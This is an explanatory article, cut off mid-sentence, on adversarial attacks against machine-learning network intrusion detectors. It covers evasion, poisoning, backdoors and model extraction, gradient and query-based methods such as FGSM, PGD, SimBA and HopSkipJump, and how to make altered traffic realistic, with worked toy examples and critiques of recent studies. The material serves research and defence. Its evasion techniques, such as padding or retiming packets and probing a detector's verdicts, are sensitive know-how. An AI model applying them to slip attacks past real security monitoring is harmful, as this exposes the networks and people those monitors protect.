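# Small adversarial changes that mislead learned security systems

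## How learned defences turn activity into decisions

Learned security systems use patterns found in data to classify computer activity as harmless or hostile. Older systems use hand-written rules. Organisations use learned systems to check network traffic, files and the activity of individual machines, and some also let the system choose the response. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the activity or to the model's training data that causes the system to classify activity incorrectly. The change can be small, such as a few extra packets in a connection or a few hundred false records in a training set of millions. Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies these attacks and the defences against them, developed partly within computer security, and spam filters were among its first targets.

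Much of the research concerns the network intrusion detection system (NIDS), software that watches network traffic and raises an alert when the traffic looks like an attack. A host-based system does the same for one machine, using the records its operating system keeps. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998), an early account of how such systems fail, describes a weakness in each. The host-based system has good information about its own machine but misses low-level manipulation of the network. The NIDS covers many machines from one place but has to infer from the packets alone what each machine did with them.

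### From packets to a verdict

Ptacek and Newsham use a model with four components, which collect events, analyse them, store the results and take countermeasures. Learned systems fit this model and differ mainly in how they analyse events. The example below illustrates the steps using an invented connection and round numbers.

When an office laptop connects to a server on the internet, a sensor copies every packet that passes. The sensor is usually passive, so traffic keeps flowing if the sensor crashes, and an attacker who can crash it leaves the network unmonitored. Ptacek and Newsham call this property "fail-open".

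Software then groups the packets into flows. A flow is the set of packets that share the same two addresses, two port numbers and protocol. It closes when the connection ends or carries no packets for a set time. The laptop's flow contains 40 packets totalling 12,000 bytes over 2 seconds.

The system computes features from the flow, which are the numbers the model receives as input. Suppose there are five: duration, packet count, byte count, packets per second and mean packet size in bytes. The laptop's flow becomes x = (2, 40, 12,000, 20, 300). The model receives nothing else about the connection, so it cannot distinguish between two flows with the same five numbers, even if one of them is sending payroll data to a thief.

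The features also depend on one another. If the laptop sends ten more packets of 60 bytes within the same 2 seconds, the list becomes (2, 50, 12,600, 25, 252), with four of the five numbers changed. In their survey of attacks on learned NIDS, *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024) give this interdependence as one reason why findings about images do not carry over directly. Deep neural networks can learn their own features from less processed data, so experts don't have to design them. Ennaji and colleagues say these networks improve detection but are still vulnerable.

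The model turns the input x into a score f(x), here between 0 and 1, and the system compares the score with a threshold τ. With f(x) = 0.83 and τ = 0.80, the flow triggers an alert. To avoid the alert, an attacker needs a perturbation δ, a small deliberate change to the input, that brings f(x + δ) below 0.80. Lowering the score to 0.79 works as well as lowering it to 0.01.

The threshold, τ, is hard to set because attacks are rare. Suppose a network carries 10 million flows a day, of which 100 are hostile, and a model catches 90% of the hostile flows and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It produces 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. For half the alerts to be real at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about nine in a million. Operators can raise τ to reduce false alerts, but the model then misses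 more hostile flows, even when attackers do nothing to disguise them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that anomaly detection needs low rates of both kinds of error, and that trying to meet all these demands together leaves models open to attack.

The system then stores the alert and queues it for an analyst, or responds automatically, for example by closing the connection or blocking an address. Most commercial products had some form of automatic response by 1998, according to Ptacek and Newsham, who also warned that an attacker could trigger it to cut off legitimate users. In a system that only raises alerts, a false positive wastes an analyst's time.

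### Four kinds of learned defence

Traditional defences that don't use learning look for signatures, which are fixed patterns, such as strings of characters, that appear in known attacks. Signatures give few false alarms but miss new attacks. Learned defences try to catch new attacks in different ways, and what an attacker has to do depends on the method used.

A *classifier* learns from examples labelled "harmless" or "attack". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. This produces a boundary between the harmless and attack traffic in the examples. A classifier tends to be good at detecting attacks that resemble its examples, but its accuracy is not guaranteed across the large range of possible inputs that the examples don't cover. An attacker tries to alter an attack so that it falls on the harmless side of the boundary.

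An *anomaly detector* learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. Suppose the mean packet size of normal flows averages 500 bytes, with a standard deviation of 100, and the detector flags anything more than three standard deviations away. A flow with a mean of 180 bytes raises an alert, but padding its packets to a mean of 210 bytes avoids the alert. The detector can catch an attack that nobody has seen before if the attack measurably changes behaviour, but it raises more false alarms than signatures do. The attacker must make the attack look normal, which may be harder than making it look unlike known attacks.

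Both kinds of defence become less accurate as activity changes, for example when staff start working from home, a department adopts a new video service, or criminals change their tools. Such change over time in what normal or malicious activity looks like is called concept drift. Ennaji and colleagues write that anomaly detectors need no continuous updates once the typical behaviour has been computed, but this can hold only while typical behaviour stays the same. If new software in the example raises the average packet size to 700 bytes with the same spread, the old upper limit of 800 bytes is only one standard deviation above the mean. On a bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of normal flows would then raise alerts.

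A *retrained model* is a classifier or anomaly detector that its owner updates on recent activity, perhaps nightly. Retraining keeps false alarms down, but it also adds recent traffic to the training set, and some of that traffic may have come from an attacker.

A *policy* is a learned rule that chooses an action based on what the defender observes, such as isolating a machine, blocking an address or doing nothing. Policies usually come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulated or real environment and receives a numerical reward, for instance a large penalty for each compromised machine and a small one for each interrupted user. Unlike a classifier's error, which mislabels one flow, a policy's error changes the network and therefore what the policy observes next. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty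 years of research that shares its title with the NIST taxonomy, note that both altered observations and poisoned rewards can affect such decisions.

### What "invisible" means for traffic

Most readers who know of adversarial attacks know them from images. Someone changes a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier mislabels it. Researchers approximate this standard of human perception by keeping the total change in pixel values small.

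People don't look at packets the way they look at pictures. At 10 million flows a day, operators work from alerts and summary charts, so an attacker could double the length of a connection without anyone noticing. In that respect, an attacker has more room to alter traffic than to alter a picture. But logs remain after the event, and an investigator with a reason to look a week later may find that one laptop padded its packets in a way no other laptop did.

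Network traffic, unlike a photograph, must also pass validity checks. Changing one pixel leaves an image valid, but changing one bit in a packet header can spoil its checksum, a number that lets the receiver test for damage, and most machines will discard the packet. The altered traffic has to obey the protocol, reach its destination and still carry out the attack. Vassilev and colleagues report that methods borrowed from images often break such constraints and produce inputs that could not occur in real traffic. The size of δ, the usual measure in image research, is therefore a poor guide to whether a change will pass unnoticed, since even a tiny change may be impossible in valid traffic, while a large one may be routine.

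### Goals, knowledge and access

NIST's taxonomy gives the field its common vocabulary. NIST (2026) released an initial public draft of a new edition on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on agentic systems, which are programs that take actions towards a goal, and adds an index of attacks on them. It also uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the previous edition had "AI". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) keeps the older arrangement by type of learning, stage of attack, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft's wording may still change. The definitions that follow come from the March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues, which remains the latest final text.

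It sorts attackers' goals into three types. An *integrity violation* forces wrong outputs that suit the attacker, such as a missed intrusion. An *availability breakdown* denies others timely and reliable use of the system. An attacker could cause this by corrupting the training data so badly that the alerts become worthless. A *privacy compromise* extracts information about the model or its training data.

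Attackers differ in how much they know about the system they are attacking. In a white-box attack, the attacker has "full knowledge about the ML system", including its training data and design. Few real intruders know this much, but researchers study the case to test a defence against the worst opponent. White-box attacks in this sense include adaptive attacks, which take account of the particular defence in place. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works internally, but may be able to submit inputs and receive verdicts. In a gray-box attack, the attacker's knowledge is somewhere between the two. One gray-box assumption that matters a good deal in security is that the attacker knows which features the system computes but has no access to the model that scores them.

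An attacker's access is separate from their knowledge. They may control their own traffic, some of the training records, the model itself or its source code, or they may only be able to send queries. Querying is also less simple here than in most research on images, because an online image service returns its answer to whoever asked, whereas a NIDS sends its alerts to the defenders. An outsider may have to guess the verdict from whether a connection stays open.

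Vassilev and colleagues define the main classes of attack by stage and effect. *Evasion* happens after training and uses an adversarial example, a "modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior". In *poisoning*, "an adversary interferes with a model during its training stage". A *backdoor* is a form of poisoning that makes the model err when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. *Model extraction* "extracts details of the model architecture and/or parameters". It doesn't directly harm detection, but it can give the attacker a surrogate model, a stand-in for preparing an evasion in private.

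| Attack class | Stage | What the attacker needs | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Use | Control of their own traffic | Pads packets until the score drops from 0.83 to 0.79 |
| Poisoning | Training or retraining | A way to add or alter training records | Sends odd but harmless traffic for weeks, so that odd traffic comes to count as normal |
| Backdoor | Training, then use | Influence over training records and control of later traffic | Links a rare packet length to the label "harmless", then attacks with packets of that length |
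| Model extraction | Use | Inputs to send and verdicts to observe | Varies connections, notes which ones survive and builds a copy of the model |

An attacker who can send traffic into a training set often cannot control the labels, which come from the defender's analysts or tools. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning attacks under that restriction "clean-label".

### From signatures to neural networks

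Attackers could fool intrusion detection systems before those systems used machine learning. The systems that Ptacek and Newsham studied in 1998 searched traffic for strings that indicated an attack, and the two researchers exploited differences between what the monitor reconstructed and what the target machine received. Suppose the monitor searches for the word ATTACK, and the attacker sends that word one letter per packet. In what they called insertion, the attacker adds a packet containing X that the monitor accepts and the target discards. The monitor then reads ATXTACK and finds no match, while the target reads ATTACK. They used "evasion" more narrowly than usual, for the reverse case in which the monitor wrongly discards a packet that the target accepts and so reads ATTCK.

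Stricter checking in the monitor reduces insertion but makes evasion easier. Sometimes the monitor cannot determine from a packet alone what will happen to it, because that depends on the route or the receiving machine's operating system. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular products, and all four were vulnerable to insertion, evasion and denial of service.

In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and at about the same time Lowd and Meek, showed how to get spam past linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word in a message. If "winner" and "prize" together contribute 4 points and the filter blocks at 3, a sender can add a few innocent words with a combined weight of -1.3, which lowers the score to 2.7 while leaving the message recognizable as an advertisement. Tekeste and colleagues describe Lowd and Meek's version as a "good word" attack, which relied on queries to the filter.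 Attacks on training data soon followed. Vassilev and colleagues date the first to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and the next to 2008, against spam filters.

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues made the subject famous by finding that deep neural networks for image recognition gave wrong answers after changes too small to see. They coined the term "adversarial example". Biggio and colleagues had independently reached much the same method in 2013, for models that separate malicious inputs from benign ones. Both groups assumed white-box access and treated the search for a damaging change as an optimisation problem. They solved it using the model's own gradients, which measure how its output responds to each input. Tekeste and colleagues correct the misconception that the subject began in 2014, which many writers hold because so much work on images came out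 from that year onwards.

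## How a small change can flip a detector's verdict

An attacker who wants a detector to miss an intrusion faces an optimisation problem. They start from an input x that raises an alert and look for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the model return "benign":

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) < τ

As before, f is the model's score and τ is the alert threshold. The bars around δ stand for its size, which researchers measure in several ways.

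Many researchers instead fix a budget ε, the largest change they will allow, and look for the most damaging perturbation within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express this as maximising L(θ, x + δ, y) over a set of permitted perturbations δ. L is the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the true label y, and θ stands for the model's internal numbers. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss, while the attacker leaves θ unchanged and alters the input x to increase it.

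### A detector with three features

Take an invented detector with three features, a, b and c, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. It raises an alert when this score is above zero:

score = 2.0a − 1.0b + 1.5c − 1.0

The input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) scores 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.4, so it raises an alert. If the attacker lowers a and c by 0.1 and raises b by 0.1, the input becomes (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the score falls to −0.05, which raises no alert. An attacker who controls only a must lower it by more than 0.2, because each reduction of 0.1 lowers the score by 0.2.

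Which of these changes is smallest depends on the measure. L0 is the number of features changed. L2 is the straight-line distance between the old input and the new one, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single feature. The table compares three perturbations that hide the alert, and each is the smallest by one measure.

| Perturbation δ | New score | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
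|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.10, +0.10, −0.10) | −0.05 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| (−0.21, 0, 0) | −0.02 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| (−0.12, +0.06, −0.09) | −0.035 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

L0 suits an attacker who can change only a few features. L∞ is the usual choice in image research, and most intrusion detection experiments have adopted it.

### Following the gradient

With three features and known weights, anyone can find the right direction by eye. For a neural network, the attacker can use the gradient of the loss, its rate of change with each feature. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

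x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction for each feature, so every feature moves by exactly ε. In the toy detector, the loss on an attack rises as the score falls, so the signs are minus for a, plus for b and minus for c. Setting ε = 0.1 gives the first perturbation in the table. Because the detector is linear, its slopes are the same everywhere, and no other perturbation within that L∞ budget lowers the score further. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this method on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, it raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

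They also explained why many tiny changes can have a large effect. If a linear model has n features whose weights have an average size of m, the step moves the score by ε × m × n. In the toy detector that is 0.1 × 1.5 × 3 = 0.45. With 300 features of the same average weight, an ε of 0.001 would move the score by the same amount. Random noise is far less effective because its contributions mostly cancel. Of the eight ways to move the three toy features up or down by 0.1, only one removes the alert.

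Goodfellow and colleagues went on to argue that neural networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this. Inputs and their FGSM versions lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network's output bent more along the FGSM direction than along random ones. FGSM still often works, but one long step can overshoot where the output bends.

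Suppose that in the toy detector, raising b lowers the score only until b reaches 0.28, and each further increase of 0.01 adds 0.05 to the score. A single step of 0.1 takes b to 0.30 and leaves the score at 0.07, so the detector still raises an alert. If we instead take steps of 0.03 and recalculate the slopes before each one, b rises to 0.29, then returns to 0.26 because the slope has reversed. After four steps, a and c have each changed by the maximum of 0.1, and the score is −0.01.

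Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this repeated version as the basic iterative method (BIM). It takes small steps of size α and, after each one, clips every feature back to within ε of its starting value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general form:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here Π moves the result to the nearest permitted point, which under an L∞ budget is the same clipping. Attackers often run PGD from several random starting points, in case one run gets stuck. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, but a failed PGD attack doesn't prove that no damaging perturbation exists.

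### One perturbation for many inputs

FGSM and PGD compute a new perturbation for every input. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a method for finding a single δ that changes a classifier's answer on most images. The method starts with δ at zero and works through a sample of images. For each image on which δ doesn't yet fool the classifier, it adds to δ the smallest change that flips the label, then shrinks δ to fit the size limit. It goes through the sample repeatedly until δ works on enough of the images.

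They computed such perturbations from 10,000 images, with changes limited to 10 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. On 50,000 other images, each perturbation changed 77.8% to 93.7% of the labels, depending on the network. One computed for the VGG-19 network also fooled five other networks on 54% to 74% of images. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) describes a simpler method, which runs PGD on the average loss over many inputs that share one δ.

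In a linear detector, every FGSM perturbation is universal. The perturbation in the toy example lowers any input's score by 0.45, so it hides every attack that scores less than that. An attacker can compute the perturbation in advance, which matters when a connection lasts only two seconds.

### Attacking without gradients

A black-box attacker has no gradient to follow, and some models have no useful gradient. A decision tree puts an input through threshold tests, such as whether the value *a* is above 0.37. Its output is flat between thresholds and jumps at them, so the slope is zero almost everywhere.

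An attacker can get round this by training a surrogate, running FGSM or PGD on it, and using the result against the real target. This requires labelled data like the target's training data and a good idea of which features the target computes, but no contact with the target before the attack. The method depends on transfer, the tendency of perturbations made for one model to work on another, and a rough copy can be enough. A surrogate of the toy detector with weights 1.2, −0.3 and 2.2 has all three weights wrong but their signs right, so FGSM yields the same perturbation. If the surrogate also had the wrong sign for b, the perturbation would lower the real score by only 0.25, and the detector would still raise the alert.

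An attacker who can submit inputs and read back scores doesn't need a surrogate. Raising feature a by 0.01 lifts the toy score from 0.40 to 0.42, which reveals a weight of 2.0. Four queries, one for the original input and one for each feature, recover the full formula. A neural network's slopes vary with the input, so the attacker has to keep measuring them. The ZOO attack estimates gradients this way. SimBA, a cruder attack, changes one feature at a time and keeps any change that lowers the score. Trying both directions for each of 42 features, in two passes, takes up to about 170 queries per input.

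If the target returns only "alert" or "benign", an attacker usually learns nothing from small test changes, because the verdict stays the same. Instead, they need one input on each side of the boundary and can repeatedly halve the distance between the two. In the toy detector, with b and c fixed, the verdict flips when a is 0.3, and ten queries between 0 and 0.5 locate that point to within 0.0005. HopSkipJump, an attack of this kind, then searches along the boundary for a crossing closer to the original input.

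### Which types of model fail more

Four comparisons from 2025 and 2026 applied these attacks to intrusion detectors. All four altered features that software had already computed from recorded traffic, and none sent altered traffic across a network. The detection rates therefore show only how models respond to changed feature values.

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, reported the largest difference between models. They used ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of 1.2 million flows from internet-connected devices, with 30 features per flow. They trained a convolutional neural network (CNN), a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is designed for sequences, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. They measured ε in standard deviations, so 0.01 means a hundredth of a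 feature's usual spread. The table gives the share of test flows each model labelled correctly.

| Model | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.1% | 95.5% | 85.4% | 49.5% | 28.7% |
| LSTM | 99.4% | 85.0% | 68.6% | 51.3% | 29.6% |
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.9% | 26.6% | 28.0% |

Raj and colleagues blame the forest's collapse on its thresholds. A tiny change can push a feature across a threshold and send the input down another branch, whereas a neural network's output changes smoothly. They recommend CNNs for live systems.

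There are good reasons to doubt this explanation. Because a forest has no gradient, Raj and colleagues attacked it with perturbations made for the CNN, and at ε = 0.01 these did far more damage to the forest than to the CNN. The choice of features may be responsible. The features included the flow's identifier, timestamp and port numbers, all converted to ordinary numbers. If ports were spread evenly over their range of 0 to 65,535, an ε of 0.01 would move a port number by about 190. Port 80, which web servers use, would become 270 or a negative number. A forest that had learned to recognise attacks by their timestamps and port numbers would fail under such a change, but its failure would be weak evidence about forests in general. They report no run without these features.

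The accuracy figures also need careful interpretation. The models chose among twelve classes, so a port scan labelled as a flood counts as an error even though it would still raise an alert. The forest's accuracy of 26.8% almost matches the share of benign flows in the test set, 26.9%, which suggests that it labelled nearly everything benign. The "CNN" is a stack of six fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer, and it has no convolutions. The recommendation is therefore based on a different type of network from the one it names.

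Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, got nearly the opposite result on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used benchmark. Zaro removed identifiers, addresses, ports and timestamps, and allowed changes only to the 42 of the remaining 82 features that an attacker's own machine can influence. Zaro set each model's threshold to flag about 1% of harmless flows. The limit on the size of the changes, ε, is on a logarithmic scale, so ε = 0.2 lets a typical feature change by a factor of about 1.9 and ε = 0.5 by a factor of 5.

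At ε = 0.2, under the strongest attack on each model, a random forest and XGBoost (another method that combines many trees) detected 99.7% of attack flows, a convolutional neural network (CNN) detected 90.9%, and a small transformer detected 94.6%. At ε = 0.5, white-box PGD cut the CNN's detection rate to 22.0% and the transformer's to 82.4%, and SimBA cut them to 18.7% and 66.7%. Perturbations transferred from a surrogate model were much less effective, leaving the CNN at 75.8%. Random changes of the same size left it at 96.7%, so the larger drops were due to the direction of the changes.

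To check whether the trees scored high only because the attacks on them were poor, Zaro used an exact solver to search all the permitted changes to up to 200 flows per type of attack in each of five runs. At ε = 0.5, the solver proved that at least 98.8% of these flows could not be hidden from the forest by any permitted change, and at least 99.3% could not be hidden from XGBoost. Most altered flows in the main experiment were internally inconsistent. For example, a flow's bytes-per-second figure might no longer equal its bytes divided by its duration. Correcting these inconsistencies after every step barely changed the results.

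So thresholds alone do not make a model fragile. Zaro suggested that the trees may rely on features the attacker couldn't change, such as the server's replies, but did not test this. That explanation would also fit the collapse that Raj and colleagues saw, since their attacker could change every feature. But the two experiments also differ in data, features and scoring, and neither separates these causes.

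Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested more models and found tree methods at both ends of the range. The study used 6.3 million flows from NF-UQ-NIDS, which merges several benchmarks. Alatawi ran eight attacks on one surrogate neural network and tried the results on fifteen models, including the surrogate. The test set mixed 230,879 unaltered attack flows with 205,224 altered ones. The random forest detected 65% of this mixture, down from 97% of unaltered attacks alone, while LightGBM, also an ensemble of trees, fell from 98% to 87%. Those figures imply that the forest caught about 30% of the altered flows and LightGBM about 75%.

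The type of attack mattered as much as the type of model. PGD, FGSM and DeepFool, which estimates the shortest route across the decision boundary, had median success rates of 82% to 88% across the models. HopSkipJump averaged 53%. An L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for very small changes, and JSMA, which alters a few influential features, had the lowest medians. A perturbation that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary may well not cross another model's, although DeepFool's success shows that this doesn't always hold. Alatawi gives no ε, so nobody can compare these rates with the others at equal strength. The rates also include attacks that the models would have missed unaltered. On average, the models missed 13% of unaltered attacks.

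A model that withstands perturbations may still miss new attacks. When Zaro retrained the models without one family of attacks and then tested them on that family, the average detection rate was 76.2% for the forest, 40.2% for XGBoost, 25.8% for the CNN and 22.8% for the transformer.

### Whether deeper networks are easier to fool

elShehaby and Matrawy (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, varied the number of hidden layers, the layers between a network's input and its output. They trained five fully connected networks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a benchmark of traffic from a simulated company network, using 78 features in standardised units. They trained five more on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and attacked all ten with FGSM. In the table, the parameter counts follow from the widths of the layers in the traffic networks.

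| Hidden layers | Parameters | Attacks detected, ε = 0 | Attacks detected, ε = 0.06 | Attacks detected, ε = 0.1 | Digits correct, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,100 | 100% | 99.8% | 70.0% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 13,500 | 100% | 97.8% | 53.3% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 30,000 | 99.9% | 95.6% | 28.5% | 47.9% |
| 4 | 145,000 | 100% | 95.4% | 32.5% | 50.1% |
| 5 | 153,000 | 99.9% | 59.2% | 0.0% | 45.1% |

Adding layers did not improve performance on unaltered traffic and made the networks much easier to fool. At ε = 0.1, the deepest network missed every attack but was still 80% accurate, because four in five test flows were harmless. On the digits, however, the deeper networks did slightly better than the shallowest when the inputs were altered.

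elShehaby and Matrawy explain the contrast by the number of inputs. An image of 784 pixels gives an attacker so many places to make changes that even a shallow network is vulnerable. With only 78 features a shallow network has some natural protection, which extra layers then erode by making the model more complex.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) supports the part about inputs, proving that, before training, the vulnerability of many common networks grows with the square root of the number of inputs. By that rule, the digit networks start out about 3.2 times as vulnerable as the traffic networks. But the proof also shows that this vulnerability does not depend on how the layers are arranged, so the effect of depth remains unexplained unless it arises during training.

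Evidence from image networks is mixed on whether depth makes a network easier to mislead. *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that ResNet152 was only marginally more susceptible than ResNet18, despite having more than eight times as many layers. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that, in image networks trained on altered inputs as a defence, removing some of the last layers improved robustness, and narrowing the last layers had a similar effect.

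elShehaby and Matrawy changed width and depth together, so their experiment can't fully separate the two. Size alone fits their results poorly, though. Between three and four hidden layers the number of parameters grew almost fivefold and detection rose slightly, while the fifth layer added only 6% more parameters and detection fell to zero.

They also used only FGSM, a one-step attack, and a shallow network that withstands it might not withstand PGD, which takes many steps. They give one result per network and don't measure how much it would vary if they retrained the network. That variation can be large. Across Zaro's five training runs, the same CNN detected between 7.1% and 31.5% of flows under the same SimBA attack. The difference between three and four layers could easily be due to chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for a fall from 70% to zero.

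## From altered features to traffic that can be sent

The attacks in the previous section changed feature values that software had already computed. An intruder normally cannot reach those values because they are inside the detection system. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2022) describes this system as one of the most protected parts of a network. Anyone who gained access to it could turn off the alerts and would not need a perturbation. However, an intruder can send more packets, make them longer or send them at different times, and the system then computes its features from the traffic it receives.

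FGSM or PGD gives the attacker feature values that would fool the model. The attacker must then find traffic that produces those values, which researchers call the inverse feature-mapping problem. If z is a real object, such as a flow, and φ is the procedure that computes its features, then x = φ(z) is easy to calculate. But a given x may correspond to many objects z or to none.

A flow of 10 packets that totals 5,000 bytes and lasts 2 seconds has an average packet size of 500 bytes. Many different flows share those figures. A gradient method may well produce values that no flow can have, such as 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and an average of 300 bytes, or a count of 12.7 packets.

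This problem hardly arises with images, because a changed set of pixel values is already an image. Sometimes an attacker can also use the gradient through φ to work out how to change the object itself. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) treats the harder case, in which φ can be neither reversed nor differentiated, with software as the main example. Flow features pose much the same difficulty, since a packet count can change only by whole numbers.

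### Four constraints

Pierazzi and colleagues call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of numerical inputs the feature space. They list four constraints that anyone designing an attack in the problem space should state in advance. Earlier work had mentioned each constraint, but never all four together.

*Available transformations* are the changes the attacker can make. A sender can add, pad or delay packets, but can't remove packets that the attack needs. The sender also can't directly control the replies, although a different request may lead to a different reply.

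*Preserved semantics* means that the altered object must still do its job. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence by a set of tests that both versions must pass. For traffic, a test might check that a stolen file arrives complete. Timing can also matter, since a flood of 10,000 packets that overwhelms a server in one second will probably do nothing if spread over an hour.

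*Plausibility* means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. Checking this usually takes human judgement, and for traffic, a person may look only when an investigator later reviews the logs.

*Robustness to preprocessing* means the change survives whatever happens to the object before the model receives it. One early attack on a malware detector added entries to an Android app's list of requested permissions, and Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a simple check for unused permissions would remove them. In a network, a firewall that discards malformed packets could also remove an attacker's padding.

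The list does not include the size of the perturbation, and Pierazzi and colleagues argue that limiting it matters less in the problem space.

### Side-effect features

An attacker who changes real traffic to move one feature usually moves others too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unintended changes side-effect features. If the attacker wants the features x + δ, the altered object z′ actually has the features

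φ(z′) = x + δ + η

where η is the side effect. The attack works only if the model is still wrong after η has been added.

Suppose the attacker wants to lower the average packet size in the example flow and adds 10 packets of 100 bytes within the same 2 seconds. The flow now has 20 packets and 6,000 bytes, and the average falls from 500 to 300 bytes. But the packet rate also doubles from 5 to 10 a second, the byte rate rises from 2,500 to 3,000 a second, and the minimum packet size falls to 100 bytes.

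Whether this helps depends on the model. Suppose an invented detector uses two features and raises an alert when this score is above 1.3:

score = (average packet size ÷ 500) + (packets per second ÷ 10)

The original flow scores 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5. An attack in feature space that lowers only the average would reduce the score to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and the alert would disappear. The real padded flow scores 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6, so the padding makes it look more suspicious. The attacker could fix this by spreading the 20 packets over 4 seconds, which returns the rate to 5 a second and the score to 1.1. That doubles the flow's duration, which doesn't affect the score only because this detector ignores duration.

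Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish two ways to search for a working object. A gradient-driven search starts from the desired δ and looks for transformations that come close to it. A problem-driven search applies the available transformations and keeps whatever helps. The problem-driven search never aims for impossible traffic, but it requires a way to tell whether a change has helped.

### A universal perturbation under constraints

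Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much weaker an attack becomes when the features must be consistent with one another. They attacked a detector trained by reinforcement learning on two days of traffic from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The detector used 76 features and labelled 99.78% of test flows correctly.

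The features fell into three groups. The attacker could directly change five: the number of packets and the number of bytes in each direction, and the duration. Software recalculated another eight, including packets per second and average packet size, from those five. The other 63 stayed fixed. No feature could change by more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attacker had white-box access.

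The constraints cut the performance of BIM, which applies FGSM repeatedly, by more than 50%. In the unconstrained runs, Zhang and colleagues removed the fixed features and the recalculation at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the loss came from having fewer features to change and how much from keeping the features consistent.

They then computed universal perturbations, each a single δ applied to all flows, from a random 0.1% of the training data. One version used the ordinary loss, while a customised version searched for a δ that dominates the network's response, so that its response to the altered flow is much like its response to δ alone. The table gives the approximate share of attack flows that the detector missed with the constraints in force.

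| Limit on each change | FGSM and BIM | Universal | Customised universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.025 | 20% | 35% | 70% |
| 0.040 | 40% | 40% | 90% |

The constraints greatly weakened a standard attack, but a better search under the same constraints still hid nine attacks in ten. Zaro similarly found that correcting inconsistent features after every step barely changed the results. According to Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026), in *NetDiffuser*, Sheatsley and colleagues also concluded that network constraints do not make models much more robust.

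The constraints were also looser than those on real traffic. CICFlowMeter, the tool that computed the dataset's features, also records the average gap between packets, which must change when the packet count or the duration changes. In the example flow, going from 10 to 20 packets in 2 seconds cuts the average gap from 0.22 to 0.11 seconds. Zhang and colleagues don't include this gap among the features they recalculate, so many of their altered flows probably match no possible sequence of packets. Two of the five free features describe traffic coming back from the other machine, which the attacker may not control. The attack can also lower or raise a value freely within the range found in the dataset, so it may remove packets that the intrusion needs.

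A limit of 0.04 can also be less strict than it sounds. If the longest flow in a dataset lasted 120 seconds, 0.04 of the range would be 4.8 seconds, more than double the length of the example flow. If the largest flow had 100,000 packets, the limit would allow 4,000 extra packets.

The detector's use of reinforcement learning makes little difference to these findings. During training, the model received a flow, chose a label as its action and earned a reward that depended on whether the label was right. The value it learned to predict was

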